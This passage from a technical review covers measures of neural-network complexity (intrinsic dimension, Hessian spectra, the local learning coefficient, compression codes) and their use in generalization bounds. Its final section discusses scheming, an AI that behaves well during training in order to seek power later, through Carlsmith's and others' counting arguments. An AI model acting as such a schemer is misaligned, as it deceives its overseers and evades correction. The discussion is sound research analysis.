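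This explanation needs a direct test, because the two trends come from different models with different training objectives. The estimates of λ may also have risen partly because the loss became more sharply curved. A better test would measure both quantities at the same checkpoints, especially on tasks unrelated to the pretraining data. In the example, if the 200 constraints included none of the new task's ten, λ would still rise to 100, but the new task would need nine directions, as before.

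## Thresholds, estimation error and computing cost

Tracking several measures through pretraining is informative only if the changes are larger than the measurement error. Each measure depends on settings that researchers choose, such as a target accuracy or a step size, and changing a setting can affect the result more than changing the network does.

### The target for intrinsic dimension

Li and colleagues chose a target of 90% of the baseline after looking at many plots of performance against subspace dimension. At higher targets, tiny changes in accuracy greatly change the dimension needed, which is one reason the dimension at 100% of the baseline can approach D. They expected most of their conclusions to hold under a somewhat different target, but the measured dimension can change a lot. On CIFAR-10, LeNet needed 2,900 directions to reach 90% of its baseline, or about 52% accuracy,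 but only 1,000 to reach 45% accuracy. Over that range, each additional percentage point took about 260 directions on average.

The choice of baseline also affects the measured intrinsic dimension. On CIFAR-10, the intrinsic dimensions of fully connected networks of different sizes varied by a factor of 5.0 when each network had to reach 90% of its own baseline, but by a factor of 1.52 when they all had to reach 50% accuracy. A common target is therefore better for comparing networks.

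Li and colleagues set the target as an accuracy because the scale of the loss differs between models, and the loss may include weight penalties. But models with the same accuracy can have different losses. Suppose two classifiers both get 90% of digits right, but one always gives its top guess 90% probability and the other 99.9%, with the rest split equally among the other digits. Their average cross-entropy losses are 0.54 and 0.91. A dimension measured at a target accuracy therefore can't be compared directly with a prediction from N_eff, which needs a loss tolerance.

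Many published values come from a single run at each subspace size. The same paper gives LeNet's intrinsic dimension on MNIST as both 290 and 225, and the fully connected network's as both 750 and 650. Differences of 15% to 30% between single measurements may therefore mean little. Training failures also cause errors. The measured dimension is too high if training fails in a subspace, and the target is too low if it fails in the full network. Some of the deeper fully connected networks failed to train in full but trained stably in a subspace.

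### Dense, sparse and Fastfood projections

Each combination of subspace size and random seed needs its own training run, and every training step involves the D × d random matrix P. A dense P, which has no zero entries, takes up 0.6 gigabytes for 750 directions in the fully connected MNIST network and would take up 2.5 terabytes for 500,000 directions in SqueezeNet.

A sparse projection makes each entry of the projection matrix P non-zero with probability 1/√D. For SqueezeNet, about one entry in 1,100 is non-zero, but each non-zero entry took 24 bytes in the software that Li and colleagues used, so P would still need about 13 gigabytes.

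The Fastfood transform avoids storing P. It turns the d trained numbers into changes to the weights as follows.

1. Flip the sign of each number at random.
2. Multiply by a Hadamard matrix, which contains only 1s and −1s and mixes all the numbers together. A fast algorithm does this in about d log d operations.
3. Shuffle the results.
4. Multiply each one by its own random Gaussian number.
5. Multiply by the Hadamard matrix again.

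This gives about d outputs, and repeating it with new random choices gives the rest of the D outputs. The combined result acts much like a dense Gaussian matrix, but its storage grows only in proportion to D.

Li and colleagues timed one forward and backward pass through each projection, with d set to 1% of D. They extrapolated the figures marked with an asterisk because those tests ran out of memory.

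| D | Dense (seconds) | Sparse (seconds) | Fastfood (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.017 | 0.0002 | 0.018 |
| 1 million | 1.07* | 0.002 | 0.020 |
| 60 million | 4,399* | 0.53* | 0.79 |

The projection can also affect the result. With 750 sparse directions in the MNIST network, about 19% of the weights would not be part of any direction, so they would never change. Researchers should therefore report which projection they used along with the dimension.

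Even with Fastfood, training on ImageNet took six to seven days on four GPUs for each subspace size. Five sizes would take 120 to 140 GPU-days at that rate, and the experiment still gave only a lower limit on the intrinsic dimension.

### Hessian eigenvalues that are never exactly zero

Computed eigenvalues of a real network's Hessian are almost never exactly zero, so in practice the Hessian's rank is a count of eigenvalues above some cut-off. If the largest eigenvalue is 100, rounding in 32-bit arithmetic alone can hide those below about 0.00001. Computing the Hessian on a sample of the data adds more error, as does stopping training before the minimum.

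The Hessian of a network with a million weights has a trillion entries, so researchers avoid writing it out. They can multiply it by a vector by differentiating the gradient along that vector, which takes about as much computation as two gradient calculations. The Lanczos algorithm estimates eigenvalues from a series of these products.

1. Start with a random vector of length 1.
2. Multiply it by the Hessian, subtract the parts that lie along earlier vectors, and rescale the result to length 1.
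3. Repeat this k times, recording the overlaps and lengths in a small k × k matrix.
4. Compute the eigenvalues of the small matrix.

The largest estimates soon match the largest eigenvalues of the Hessian, but the eigenvalues crowded near zero remain hard to tell apart. Rounding errors can produce false copies of large eigenvalues unless the algorithm stores all the earlier vectors and subtracts each new vector's components along them. Storing 100 vectors takes 4.4 gigabytes for a network with 11 million weights and 2.8 terabytes for one with 6.9 billion.

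If no eigenvalue is negative, leaving out the smaller ones lowers N_eff(z) by at most their sum divided by z. For the spectrum with ten eigenvalues of 100 and 990 of 0.001, the omitted sum is 0.99. The ten largest eigenvalues give 9.9 of the full 10.9 at z = 1, but only 10 of 505 at z = 0.001. A few Hessian–vector products are enough to estimate the omitted sum. The average of vᵀHv over random vectors v with entries of 1 and −1 estimates the sum of all the eigenvalues, and subtracting the largest ones leaves the omitted sum.

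Lanczos can also estimate N_eff for the whole spectrum, because the share of the starting vector that lies along each group of eigenvectors indicates roughly how many eigenvalues are in that group. The estimate from a single starting vector is noisy, with a typical error of 4.4 on a value of 10.9 in the example at z = 1. Averaging over 20 starting vectors reduces the error to about 1. At 100 matrix-vector products per starting vector, this takes about as much computation as 4,000 gradient calculations.

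### Estimating λ by sampling

The usual estimate of the local learning coefficient at a solution w* is

λ̂ = nβ × (average sampled loss − loss at w*),

where the samples come from the distribution proportional to

exp(−nβL(w) − ½γ|w − w*|²).

Here L is the average training loss over n data points, β is the inverse temperature, and γ is the strength of a pull towards w*. If the volume with excess loss below ε is proportional to ε^λ, the average excess loss under the weighting e^(−nβε) is exactly λ/(nβ), so multiplying it by nβ gives λ.

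To draw the samples, researchers mostly use stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD). Starting at w*, each step changes the weights by

−½η[nβ∇L(w) + γ(w − w*)] + √η × Gaussian noise,

where η is the step size and the gradient comes from a small batch of data.

If the step size η is too small, the samples don't spread out enough and the estimate is too low. If it is too large, they spread too far or diverge. In *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes*, Cai (2026) calculates that for the loss u², where λ is ½, one step size gives an estimate of 0.526 and doubling it gives 0.556.

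**Temperature and pull.** Watanabe proved that with β = 1/log n the estimate is unbiased as n grows, under conditions that include sampling correctly from a bounded region. For a quadratic loss, the variance along direction i is 1/(nβh_i + γ), so the estimate is

½ Σ h_i/(h_i + γ/(nβ)) = ½ N_eff(γ/(nβ)).

The pull and temperature therefore set a cut-off, as z does for the Hessian. The table applies the settings from two studies to the quadratic loss with ten steep directions. The true λ of this loss is 500. The last column shows roughly how many steps plain SGLD needs to spread out along the shallow directions if each step corrects a tenth of the displacement along the steep ones.

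| Settings | nβ | γ | Cut-off | Estimated λ | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep linear benchmark | 72,382 | 1 | 0.000014 | 493 | 1 million |
| Pythia | 30 | 300 | 10 | 4.6 | 110 |

The Pythia settings make sampling fast by ignoring almost all the shallow directions.

### Why an estimate describes a finite scale

λ is defined in the limit of zero tolerance, but the sampler explores weights whose excess loss averages λ̂/(nβ). According to Urdshals and colleagues, Chen and Murfet proved in 2025 that temperature acts like a resolution dial, so that the sampler in effect ignores finer detail in the loss landscape. Urdshals and colleagues say that this effect is not yet fully understood. In theory the factor nβ cancels the effect of temperature, but in practice their estimates changed with it. The recommended β did not give them stable estimates, which is why they used nβ = 30.

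At that setting, an estimate of 100 means that the sampled models had an average loss 3.3 above the original, which lowers the typical probability of the correct token by a factor of about 28. The estimate therefore describes a region of badly damaged models, whose increase in loss is far above the tolerance of 0.5 in the compression tests. The setting may also explain why the estimates stayed in the hundreds for models with up to billions of weights. Guessing uniformly among 50,000 tokens gives a loss of 10.8, so an estimate above about 325 would require the sampled models to do worse than uniform guessing.

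Lowering the temperature doesn't always solve the problem. For the loss u²v², λ is ½, but Cai calculates that exact sampling at nβ = 10,000 with a weak pull gives an estimate of 0.43. The gap shrinks only logarithmically as nβ grows. By the same formula, reaching 0.495 would require an nβ of about 10⁸⁵.

### Accuracy where the true λ is known

Aoyagi's formula gives exact learning coefficients for deep linear networks, so estimates can be checked against it. In 2024, Furman and Lau found that SGLD estimates followed the formula closely in networks with up to 100 million weights. However, the formula gives only the lowest λ in each network, and they tested randomly chosen solutions, which may have a higher λ. In small ReLU networks, they compared SGLD with a slower sampler that computes gradients on the full dataset. The two agreed almost exactly, and SGLD's speed advantage grew with dataset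 size.

Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025), in *From Global to Local*, calculated the exact λ at every solution they tested. Their "special" solutions have the lowest λ and lie where many families of solutions cross. The "generic" solutions have matrices of randomly chosen ranks and are usually less degenerate. Finding the exact λ of a generic solution is so laborious that they used networks with at most about 10,000 weights for these, compared with up to about 100 million for special solutions.

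The experiments compared plain SGLD with four variants. Two adapt the step size for each weight, as the training algorithms RMSProp and Adam do, and two (SGHMC and SGNHT) add momentum. Each run took 50,000 steps and discarded the first 45,000.

At special solutions, every sampler had an average error close to zero at some step size, but identifying that step size requires knowing the exact answer. For plain SGLD, many runs at those step sizes diverged. The RMSProp and Adam versions were accurate over a wider range of step sizes and varied less, especially in the larger networks. Hitchcock and Hoogland prefer RMSProp because its failures are easy to notice. When the step size is too large, its estimates jump far above D/2, the largest possible true value.

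The comparison of special and generic solutions in small networks gave a different ranking, with the two momentum samplers best overall. Plain SGLD's estimates were accurate at generic solutions but too low at special ones, so it would exaggerate the difference between the two kinds. The RMSProp and Adam versions gave estimates that were consistently too high at generic solutions, and Hitchcock and Hoogland can't explain why.

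They also checked how often the estimates ranked pairs of networks correctly, and the RMSProp and Adam versions again did best. But this is an easier test than detecting small changes during training, because networks in the 10-million class were between 500 and 2,000 units wide, and that difference in width alone can change λ about 16-fold.

Deep linear networks also leave out some of the hardest cases, because their λ is always half the local codimension, whereas in general it can be lower. Nobody knows the true λ for a small transformer, so Hitchcock and Hoogland could test only whether estimates were consistent. RMSProp gave consistent curves over training, but plain SGLD did not.

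### Noise from small batches

The estimate multiplies any error in the loss at w* by nβ. An error of 0.001 shifts the estimate by 72 under the benchmark's settings and by 0.03 under the Pythia settings.

Cai studies an alternative that doesn't need the loss at w*. The sampled loss has a variance of about λ/(nβ)², so multiplying the variance by (nβ)² also estimates λ. But measuring each loss on small batches increases the variance. In a test on the loss u², where λ is ½, this method gave 6.8. Cai corrects the estimate by measuring the loss of the same weights on several batches and subtracting the part of the variance that comes from the batches. This reduced the estimate to 0.58.

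The correction can even reverse a trend. Cai trained five small networks on MNIST and measured them during training.

| Estimate, average of five networks | After 1 pass | After 40 passes | After 100 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average sampled loss minus current loss | −3,161 | 253 | 373 |
| Variance, uncorrected | 3,084 | 801 | 559 |
| Variance, corrected | 1,385 | 180 | 228 |

The first estimate starts out negative because the network isn't yet at a minimum and the sampler moves downhill. Between 40 and 100 passes, the uncorrected variance fell in all five networks while the corrected variance rose. At 40 passes, batch noise made up 77.5% of the uncorrected variance. This late rise in the corrected variance also appeared in 19 of 20 combinations of network and pull strength, though its size depended on the pull. Cai treats the corrected value as a measure of the landscape at a chosen scale,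 not as λ, because a slope can raise it even without curvature.

### The cost for a large language model

One estimate of λ for the 6.9-billion-weight Pythia model took Urdshals and colleagues about 3.5 hours on one H200, a GPU with 141 gigabytes of memory. They ran four chains of 100 steps, and each step used 32 texts of 2,048 tokens. The run time was this low partly because the chains were short, one five-hundredth as long as those in the deep linear benchmark.

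For their compression counts, Urdshals and colleagues chose a tolerance of 0.5 because the loss curves bend there, and other tolerances gave curves of similar shape. These counts require evaluating the model at each level of compression, plus any retraining. Prequential codes require repeated training. If one retrains from scratch each time the number of labels doubles, and training time is proportional to the amount of data, the total training time is at most about twice that of the last run.

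### Which comparisons are safe

It is safest to compare the order and trend of estimates within one architecture, with every setting fixed. Urdshals and colleagues compare each Pythia model only with itself at different stages of training, assuming that any effect of temperature is similar throughout. Comparing their estimates between model sizes would be riskier because the step size ranged from 0.001 for the smallest model to 0.000003 for the largest.

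Fixed settings make a trend reproducible but don't guarantee that it reflects the network, as the opposite trends in the MNIST experiment show. Repeating the measurement with a second target, cut-off or pull strength helps check this. Absolute values from different protocols are not comparable, so an estimated λ of 300 in one study and 600 in another doesn't show that the second network is more complex.

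| Measure | Choices that matter most | Main errors | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic dimension | Target, baseline, projection | Failed subspace training makes it too high; single runs are noisy | One training run per subspace size and seed |
| Hessian rank and N_eff(z) | Cut-off | Leaving out small eigenvalues makes N_eff too low | About two gradient calculations per Lanczos step |
| Local learning coefficient (λ) | Temperature, pull, step size | Finite scale, poor sampling, batch noise | 3.5 hours on one H200 for Pythia-6.9B |
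| Prequential description length | Architecture, training algorithm, order of the data | Poor training makes it too long | About two full training runs if the data double at each stage |
| Counts from pruning or quantizing | Method, tolerance | A crude method makes the count too high | One evaluation per compression level, plus any retraining |

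## What the measures support in arguments about simplicity and generalization

Even an accurate measurement of a network's complexity doesn't show that the network will generalize. People usually get from one to the other with an argument from simplicity:

1. The trained network is simple by some measure.
2. Few networks are that simple, or a reasonable prior favors the ones that are.
3. A simple network that fits the training data will therefore probably do well on new data.

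A short proof links simplicity to generalization when simplicity is measured by code length. For the learning coefficient and for curvature, the link requires further assumptions that ordinary training may not meet.

### From code length to a guarantee

The proof compares a classifier's true error with its error on n independent training examples.

1. Suppose someone picks a classifier before seeing the data. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that its true error exceeds its training error by more than t is at most e^(−2nt²).
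2. Training picks the classifier after seeing the data, so the inequality has to hold for all candidates at once. At most 2^k classifiers have a code of k bits, so the chance that any of them has a gap above t is at most 2^k · e^(−2nt²).
3. Setting this chance equal to δ and solving for t gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

gap ≤ √((k ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n).

The code length k doesn't have to be known in advance. If no code is the beginning of another, one can give each classifier a failure probability of 2^(−k)δ, and these add up to at most δ.

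Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization*, compressed a LeNet trained on MNIST to 0.38 kilobytes, or about 3,040 bits. With 60,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the formula limits the generalization gap to 13.3 percentage points. The table applies the formula to other code lengths.

| Network | Training examples | Code length (bits) | Limit on the gap (percentage points) |
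|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, code by Lotfi and colleagues | 60,000 | 3,040 | 13.3 |
| LeNet, 290 subspace numbers at 32 bits | 50,000 | 9,280 | 25.4 |
| Fully connected, 750 subspace numbers at 32 bits | 50,000 | 24,000 | 40.8 |
| Fully connected, memorizing random labels | 50,000 | At least 127,000 | At least 93.8 |
| LeNet, all 44,426 weights at 32 bits | 50,000 | 1,421,632 | 314 |

A limit of 100 points or more is vacuous because it rules nothing out. To avoid this, the code has to be shorter than about 2.9 bits per training example. The intrinsic dimensions that Li and colleagues measured in 2018 are small enough to meet this requirement. A network that gets 90% of its random labels right has a training error of 10%, so the formula can't limit its true error to less than 100%. This is appropriate, because its true error is about 90%. Weight counts from pruning also have to be converted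 to bits first. The network pruned to 10,000 weights in the earlier example takes 401,000 bits with its mask, so a limit that isn't vacuous would take about 139,000 training examples.

The proof doesn't require functions with short codes to be simple in the everyday sense. The inequality would hold even if the shortest codes went to bizarre functions, as long as one chose the code before seeing the data, though a poor choice would make the limit loose. Few networks have short codes because there are few short codes to assign. The claim that a network with a short code can fit real data needs evidence, because it depends on the data and the architecture.

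The code only has to include what the training examples determined. Architecture, random seeds and pretrained weights add nothing to its length if nobody used these examples to choose them. RoBERTa-Large has hundreds of millions of weights, but fine-tuning it on QQP in a 774-dimensional subspace produces only 774 numbers, which take about 24,800 bits to encode. With 363,000 training examples, the gap between training error and expected error on new examples is then at most 15 percentage points. This guarantee covers the fine-tuning, not the pretraining.

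*What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) applies this reasoning to AI agents that do machine-learning research and repeatedly test their ideas on the same validation data. If everything the final model took from those data fits in a short message, the agent can't have overfitted them much. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) gets its code lengths by rounding a model's parameters and running an ordinary file compressor on the result.

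### Bounds for image classifiers

To get such short codes, Lotfi and colleagues train in a random subspace and round the d trained numbers to a few levels, which they also learn. Common levels get shorter codes. With L levels and an average of H bits per number, the total is at most about

dH + L(16 + log₂ d) + 2 bits.

For example, 1,000 numbers with seven levels and H = 2.5 take about 2,700 bits instead of 32,000. The researchers try several values of d and L and add a few bits to record the choice. They also use a tighter inequality than the one above, a PAC-Bayes bound. PAC-Bayes bounds apply to a probability distribution over networks and use its Kullback–Leibler divergence from a prior in place of the code length.

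The table gives upper limits on the true error in percent, each valid with 95% confidence.

| Dataset | Error from guessing | Best earlier limit | New limit | New limit after pretraining on other images | New limit with a prior learned from part of the training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 90 | 21.7 | 11.6 | 9.0 | 1.4 |
| FashionMNIST | 90 | 46.5 | 32.8 | 28.2 | 10.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 90 | 89.9 | 58.2 | 35.1 | 16.6 |
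| CIFAR-100 | 99 | 100 | 94.6 | 81.3 | 44.4 |
| ImageNet | 99.9 | 96.5 | 93.5 | Not measured | 40.9 |

The bounds in the last column look the best, but they explain the least about why networks generalize. To compute them, the researchers first train a network on part of the data, then count only the bits needed to adjust it to the rest. The adjustment often takes almost no bits. When that happens, the bound amounts to testing a finished network on held-out data, which certifies that the network generalizes but doesn't explain why.

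The limits in the "new limit" column depend on structure in the data. On CIFAR-10, Lotfi and colleagues got a better limit for a convolutional network than for a fully connected one with the same number of weights (500,000). Shuffling the pixels removed this advantage. With shuffled labels, the limit was 100% for both networks at every subspace dimension.

Their experiments also bear on the idea that networks generalize because gradient descent on small batches is noisy. Training LeNet on the full MNIST dataset at every step gave a limit of 11.2%, compared with 11.55% for small batches. For an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10, the limits were 75.3% with the full dataset and 74.7% with small batches. The noise may still help, but these guarantees don't depend on it.

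The bounds leave a lot unexplained. The MNIST bound is about ten times the error of an ordinary LeNet, and it applies to the compressed network rather than the original. The method also gives tighter bounds for smaller networks, although larger ones tend to generalize better. While a short code implies a small generalization gap, a network with a long code may also have a small gap, and Lotfi and colleagues don't claim otherwise.

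### Bounds for language models

The proof needs independent examples and a loss with an upper limit. In text, each token depends on the ones before it, and the loss has no upper limit because a model can give the correct token a probability close to zero. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023) treated whole documents as the independent examples and mixed the model's predictions with a uniform guess to limit the loss. But language models have far more weights than training documents, so the model had to be compressed more than 100-fold. The resulting version of GPT-2 wrote gibberish, such as "th he the startedt at its".

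*Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (2024) counted tokens instead of documents. This allowed much milder compression, so the certified GPT-2 wrote more coherent text, and the method gave useful bounds for models with up to 70 billion weights. However, a token-level bound is narrower because it limits the average loss if every context from the training text stayed fixed and only the next token were drawn again, not the loss on new documents.

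Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, tightened the token-level bound. Let C be the code length in bits times ln 2, divided by the number of training tokens, and let V be the number of different tokens. Leaving out a negligible term, the average loss on redrawn tokens is at most

training loss + C ln V + s√C + √(2C) + q,

where s measures how much the loss varies from token to token and q is the loss added by rounding the weights. With 20 training tokens per weight and 3 bits per weight, C is about 0.1. Finzi and colleagues estimate that the terms after the training loss then add up to about 1.8 nats. The training loss is about 2 nats and uniform guessing gives about 11, so the guarantee is far from vacuous. Still, it allows the typical probability of the correct token to be six times lower than in training.

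The bound, computed for Pythia models with 4-bit weights, improved with model size. But C stays the same at a fixed number of bits and tokens per weight, so the terms C ln V and √(2C), which make up most of the gap, add about 2 nats at every size. The improvement comes from a lower training loss and from the smaller terms that contain s and q.

Larger models may store less information per weight. To test this, Finzi and colleagues took the length of a prequential code and subtracted the bits needed to encode the data with the final model. The difference grew roughly with the square root of the number of weights. However, it only estimates the information in the model, since nobody can decode a network from it. The researchers also say the training curve shows that the complexity is low but not why it is low.

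*Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) turned the estimate into an actual code. A student model generates samples of text from its own distribution, and a stronger teacher model selects one for the student to train on. The code records only which sample the teacher selected. The receiver has the random seed, so it can generate the same samples and repeat the student's training. Each selection takes about as many bits as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between teacher and student. On a sequence of fair coin tosses, a prequential code uses one bit for every toss, while this code uses almost none once the student has learned that heads and tails are equally likely.

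For models with 20 training tokens per weight, the code takes about 1 bit per weight. This reduces the sum of C ln V and √(2C) to about 0.64 nats, from about 2 nats at 4 bits per weight. Larger models also need fewer bits per weight, and they reach a given loss with a shorter total code. The earlier preference for small networks was therefore a result of the compression method.

The bound covers the student, which only approximates the teacher. When Qiu and colleagues trained repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens, the training loss kept falling, but the bound was lowest after about one pass and then rose. A rising bound doesn't prove that the true loss rises, and part of the rise may come from the length of the code, which keeps growing even if the model forgets what it learned earlier.

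### The learning coefficient and Bayesian prediction

Watanabe's theory links the learning coefficient λ to prediction error through the free energy F. On average, a Bayesian's loss on the next data point is the increase in F when the number of data points grows from n to n + 1. Since F is approximately nL + λ log n, this increase is

L + λ log((n + 1)/n) ≈ L + λ/n,

where L is the loss of the best parameter setting. A small λ therefore means a small excess loss. For the network with 1,100 weights, one useful tanh unit and λ = 55, the excess with 500 examples is 0.11 nats. A regular model of the same size would have an excess of 1.1.

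This result doesn't carry over to stochastic gradient descent (SGD) for several reasons.

- A Bayesian averages the predictions of all parameter settings, weighted by the posterior, while SGD returns one setting. Even a single random draw from the posterior has a larger excess loss of (λ + ν)/n, where ν is another quantity, the singular fluctuation. In a regular model that can represent the truth, ν is also D/2, so the excess doubles.
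- The formula uses the smallest λ among the best settings, because the posterior concentrates there as n grows. SGD may stop elsewhere.
- λ says nothing about L. A network that always outputs zero can have a tiny λ and a terrible loss.
- A network that memorized its training data is usually not at a minimum of the population loss, so it has no λ in the sense the theorem needs.

In Watanabe's theory, the expected difference between test loss and training loss is 2ν/n, so λ doesn't determine the generalization gap even in Bayesian learning.

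Muta and Imaizumi proved a result that doesn't assume Bayesian learning. It concerns covering numbers. The covering number of a set of functions is the smallest number of balls of radius τ that cover it, so its logarithm resembles a code length at a finite resolution. They take all parameter settings within a distance r of a setting w₀ that minimizes the population loss. The loss functions of these settings have a covering number of at most

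(1 + 2a/(τ − br²))^(2λ), for τ > br²,

where λ belongs to w₀, and a and b are constants. If 2a/(τ − br²) is 9, then 2λ = 14 gives 10¹⁴ balls, while putting D = 26 in the exponent would give 10²⁶. It follows that, with high probability, every setting in this region has a population loss of at most

training loss + 96√(2λaB/n) + b′r² + η,

where B is the largest possible loss in the region, b′ is another constant and η is a margin that sets the probability.

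The theorem requires an analytic loss and a model that can match the best possible predictor. It also requires that, at w₀, the loss on each example have no slope in directions where the population loss has no curvature. The usual log loss meets this last condition.

The bound is weak as an explanation of generalization. First, it applies only if training ends close to a minimum of the population loss, where that loss is already low. By Taylor's theorem, the loss there exceeds the minimum by at most a constant times r², which is the same order as the term b′r² that remains in the bound however large n is. Second, the constant 96 is so large that, with a = B = 1 and λ = 7, getting the term containing it below 0.1 would take about 13 million examples. Third, the proof derives the covering number from the Hessian rank and then replaces the rank with 2λ, which is never smaller than the rank,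 so the theorem gives no reason to prefer λ to the Hessian rank.

Li and Xu prove a bound on the generalization gap that applies to a trained network without assuming that it is near a perfect solution. Leaving out constants, the gap is at most the square root of d/n, where d is the Riemannian dimension and n is the number of training examples. For their widest fully connected network on MNIST, d is 48 million and n is 60,000, so the square root is about 28, although the gap can't exceed 1. The measure may still rank networks usefully. Computing the bound from training data alone also requires assuming that the main directions of the activations in the sample match those in the population. Proving that they match is an open problem.

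### Skalse's criticism of singular learning theory

Singular learning theory is the body of results that Watanabe built around λ. *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* (Joar Skalse, 2023) argues that it can't explain why neural networks generalize. The theorems hold for any singular model that meets their assumptions, including models that favor bad functions. Whether a model generalizes from few examples depends on which functions occupy a lot of its parameter space, and the theorems don't establish whether these are the simple ones.

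Skalse illustrates this with a model that has 15 parameters and outputs polynomials of degree at most four. The constant term is one parameter, the coefficient of x is a product of two others, and so on up to a product of five for x⁴. The simplest polynomial that fits the single data point (1, 1) is the constant 1, but Skalse says x⁴ has a lower λ because more changes to the parameters leave it unchanged.

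The calculation doesn't support this. The population loss behaves like the sum of the squared errors in the five coefficients. Each coefficient adds ½ to λ, whether or not its correct value is zero, so λ is 2½ for every polynomial in the model. The multiplicity m is 11 for the constant 1 and 7 for x⁴. A larger m lowers the free energy, so the theory slightly favors the constant.

The general point still holds, because in Lau and colleagues' example with w⁸, a lookup table has a lower λ than a simple function. Daniel Murfet, replying to Skalse, agreed that λ and program length measure different things. Murfet thinks the theory comes close to explaining how a model with more parameters than data can generalize at all, apart from doubts about finite data and about SGD. But Murfet says it leaves open why neural networks in particular generalize on real data. It only reduces that question to why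 L, λ and ν are low for such networks. Skalse accepted this as a statement of the criticism, and also expects a low λ to go with simplicity in real networks.

Skalse's own explanation is that simple functions take up exponentially more of a neural network's parameter space than complex ones, and that SGD behaves roughly like drawing at random from the parameter settings that fit the data. Patrick Foré replied that studying this could count as singular learning theory. Another commenter objected that SGD differs from random sampling more than people realize, since networks trained on modular addition sometimes memorize instead of generalizing. In experiments on modular addition, the learning rate can determine whether a network memorizes or generalizes, which supports the objection.

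Another concern is that the theory describes the limit of infinite data. *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* argues that for networks with many parameters, the theory's error with a realistic amount of data could be enormous. In the earlier loss with 990 shallow directions, for example, the width of the valleys affected the free energy more than the λ log n term did, even with 60,000 data points.

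### Curvature and correlations

Low curvature means that the weights can be less precise, which should reduce the number of bits needed to describe them, but that number also depends on how far the weights are from the prior mean. Suppose the prior for a weight is Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and adding Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.1 to the trained weight barely raises the loss. If the trained value is 0, the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the noisy weight's distribution from the prior is 2.6 bits. If the trained value is 3, the divergence is 9.1 bits, even with the same curvature.

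A count like N_eff therefore doesn't limit the number of alternative solutions by itself, but it can contribute to a guarantee when combined with the distance. According to Lotfi and colleagues, Dziugaite and Roy obtained the first non-vacuous bound for a neural network in 2017 by searching for a large region of low loss around a solution found by SGD. The bound guaranteed an error of at most 16.1% on a two-class version of MNIST.

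Most of the evidence that curvature predicts generalization is correlational. In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (2020), Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues trained thousands of convolutional networks with different settings and compared about 40 measures. Several measures based on sharpness, which is high when small changes to the weights raise the loss a lot, were among the best predictors. Many measures based on the size of the weights predicted generalization poorly.

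*In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020), by Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues, showed how such averages can mislead. They tested whether each measure predicted which network would generalize better when only one setting changed, such as the width or the learning rate. Every measure failed in some of these comparisons. In *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (2023), Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues tested larger and more recent networks, using versions of sharpness that are unaffected by some kinds of rescaling. Sharpness correlated mostly with training settings such as the learning rate and predicted generalization poorly. In some experiments, the sharper networks did better on images unlike the training data. A measure can therefore correlate with generalization because one training setting affects both.

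A newer measure, the regret of a prequential code, has done much better. Regret is the code's length minus the number of bits needed to encode the same labels with the final network. In *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) found that the correlation between regret and generalization error was above 0.9 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They also proved that, for networks that fit their training data almost perfectly, the average regret is an upper bound on a description length of the trained weights, and they used this to derive a generalization bound.

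The high correlation is less surprising when the final network fits the labels almost perfectly. The subtraction then removes almost nothing, so the regret is nearly the total loss on examples that the network had not yet trained on, which already measures generalization at earlier stages of training. The regret is therefore a useful predictor that needs no separate test set, but it doesn't independently explain why the network generalized.

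### Which sense of simplicity matters for scheming

Arguments from simplicity also appear in debates about what goals an AI system might learn. In *Scheming AIs* (2023), Joe Carlsmith examines whether training might produce a schemer, a model that behaves well during training as part of a plan to gain power later. One argument that it might is that many long-term goals would give a model a reason to scheme, while few goals match what its developers want. Another is that training favors simple goals, and a schemer's goal can be very simple because almost any long-term goal will do. Carlsmith distinguishes two kinds of simplicity, the length of a program that expresses what the model does and the number of parameters the network uses to encode it. He suspects that goals differ little in simplicity.

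Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope replied in *Counting Arguments Provide No Evidence for AI Doom* (2024) that the same kind of count would wrongly predict that neural networks always overfit, because far more functions fit the training data and fail on new data than succeed on both. Evan Hubinger answered that one should count programs or parameter settings instead of functions. If all long strings of bits are equally likely and a program ignores whatever comes after its end, a program of k bits accounts for a share 2^(−k) of the strings, so short programs dominate. Counted this way, most solutions don't overfit. Whether most of them scheme depends on how much of the space schemers occupy, which this argument doesn't establish.

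"Simple" can therefore mean having a short description or occupying a large volume of parameter space. Two-part codes measure the first, although they describe a network's weights or outputs, not its goal. Estimates of basin volume and λ concern the second. The two senses agree if the description length is minus the logarithm of the volume share, as in the two-part code for singular models, but they can differ for any other code. A goal that takes one line to state in English may need a lot of machinery in a network, and a goal that is hard to state may need little if the network already represents most of it.

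Current measurements are also far too coarse to detect the differences that matter here. If one goal takes 20 fewer bits to specify than another, a prior based on code length favors it by about a million to one. The estimated description length of Pythia 31M, a very small model, is 1.2 billion bits, so a difference of 20 bits is one part in 60 million. Making the tolerance ten times stricter changed that estimate by 4%. A difference of ½ in λ corresponds to about 20 bits with a trillion data points, but sampling settings alone can change estimates of λ by much more than ½.

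Better estimates would not settle the question either, because the measures apply to networks or tasks, not to goals. To compare a schemer with an honest model, one would need an example of each with the same architecture, and the result would also reflect everything else the two networks had learned. One could isolate the difference by measuring how many random directions it takes to turn one model into the other. But a small number would show only that the second model is easy to reach from the first, not that training tends to produce it.

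Generalization bounds don't help distinguish a schemer from an honest model. They limit the error on new examples from the training distribution. A schemer that behaves well on such examples meets the bound as easily as an honest model does, and the bound doesn't constrain what either would do in situations outside that distribution.
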